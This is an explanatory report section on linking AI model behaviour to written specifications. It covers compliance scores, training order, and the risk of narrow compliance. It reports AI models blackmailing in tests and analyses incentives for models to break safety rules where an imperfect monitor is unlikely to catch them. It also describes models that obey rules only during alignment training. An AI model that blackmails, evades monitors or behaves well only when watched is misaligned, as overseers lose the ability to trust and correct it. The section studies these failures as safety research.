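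Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large enough set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither the constitution nor the stories targeted blackmail. However, the models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, so a model can apparently learn what the constitution requires of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

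It is hard to tell from a training example alone what it teaches, because its effect can depend on what the model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models that got identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents discussed different specifications. An example can thus be correctly linked to a clause and still teach something else, so engineers would have to record the order of training as well as the examples.

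Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic in his *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May results are compatible with this, since they include a clear failure to generalise as well as successes. Kutasov and colleagues also tried many sets of examples, so their best results show what is possible more than what a developer should expect from a first attempt.

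### How well do models comply?

OpenAI has tested its models on the full range of the Model Spec. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3 and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, but 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. If these scores came from 587 answers that each passed or failed, the margin of error for 87% would be almost three percentage points, so the two-point decline could easily be chance. The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance.

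An average of 87% would be alarming for a clause about never deleting data without permission, though reassuring for one about tone. Scores for each section are more useful, but they come from fewer tests. If a model passes all ten tests of a clause, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. A system-level constraint needs far more than ten tests, preferably ones designed to make the model fail. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's researchers deliberately looked for failures in simulations with models from six developers.

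High compliance with a specification doesn't prove that the specification caused the behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) turned statements from published specifications into test prompts and audited 16 models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% compliance with Claude's constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, although OpenAI had no reason to train its model to follow Anthropic's document. Much of the constitution probably describes behaviour that any developer wants from a helpful assistant. To find out what a clause contributes, a developer would have to train one model with it and one without.

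Sometimes no model can satisfy a specification because two of its clauses conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to find such conflicts.

### Visible gaps or narrow compliance?

Linking every clause to tests and penalties lets a developer see gaps, such as a clause with no test or a penalty that serves no clause, and lets outsiders ask about them. The GPT-5.3 Codex example shows that such gaps exist even at a company that publishes its tests.

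The argument against tracing behaviour to a specification is that developers and models may both optimise for the linked tests. If a model scores 70% on one section, an obvious way to raise the score is to train it on situations like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training can achieve little.

Models can also learn to comply only where somebody is checking. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives when a model earns rewards for completing a task and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose breaking the rule earns four extra points, the monitor catches 20% of violations, and the model loses 15 points each time it is caught. Breaking the rule then gains 4 − 0.2 × 15 = 1 point on average. If the developer improves the monitor to catch 30%, breaking the rule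 loses half a point on average. But if the model then gets better at evading the monitor and detection falls to 25%, breaking the rule gains a quarter of a point.

Baum argues that such training favours models that treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what people want. A model that can tell alignment training from task training could learn to obey the rules only during alignment training. Every clause might then have correct links to examples and good test scores, even though a reward for finishing tasks quickly, which nobody had linked to any safety clause, had taught the model to break the rules during tasks.

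This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs, but it is a reason to start tracing from the rewards. A developer who starts from the clauses finds the examples and penalties written to serve them, but to find a reward that undermines a clause, someone has to take each reward, including those for speed or for passing tests, and ask which clauses it could make the model violate. An engineer who wants to lengthen the time step in the air traffic tool has to trace in the same direction.

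Such a review would still rely on people guessing what a reward teaches. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes measuring it instead, with a formal framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. If the method works on the largest models, a developer could link a reward to both its purpose and its measured effect, which would have been very different for the Gemini penalty.

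Narrow compliance is a good reason to keep some tests out of training, but it doesn't justify keeping fewer records. A developer who records where each test and training example came from can see when both are based on the same situations. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the model will follow the clause in other situations.
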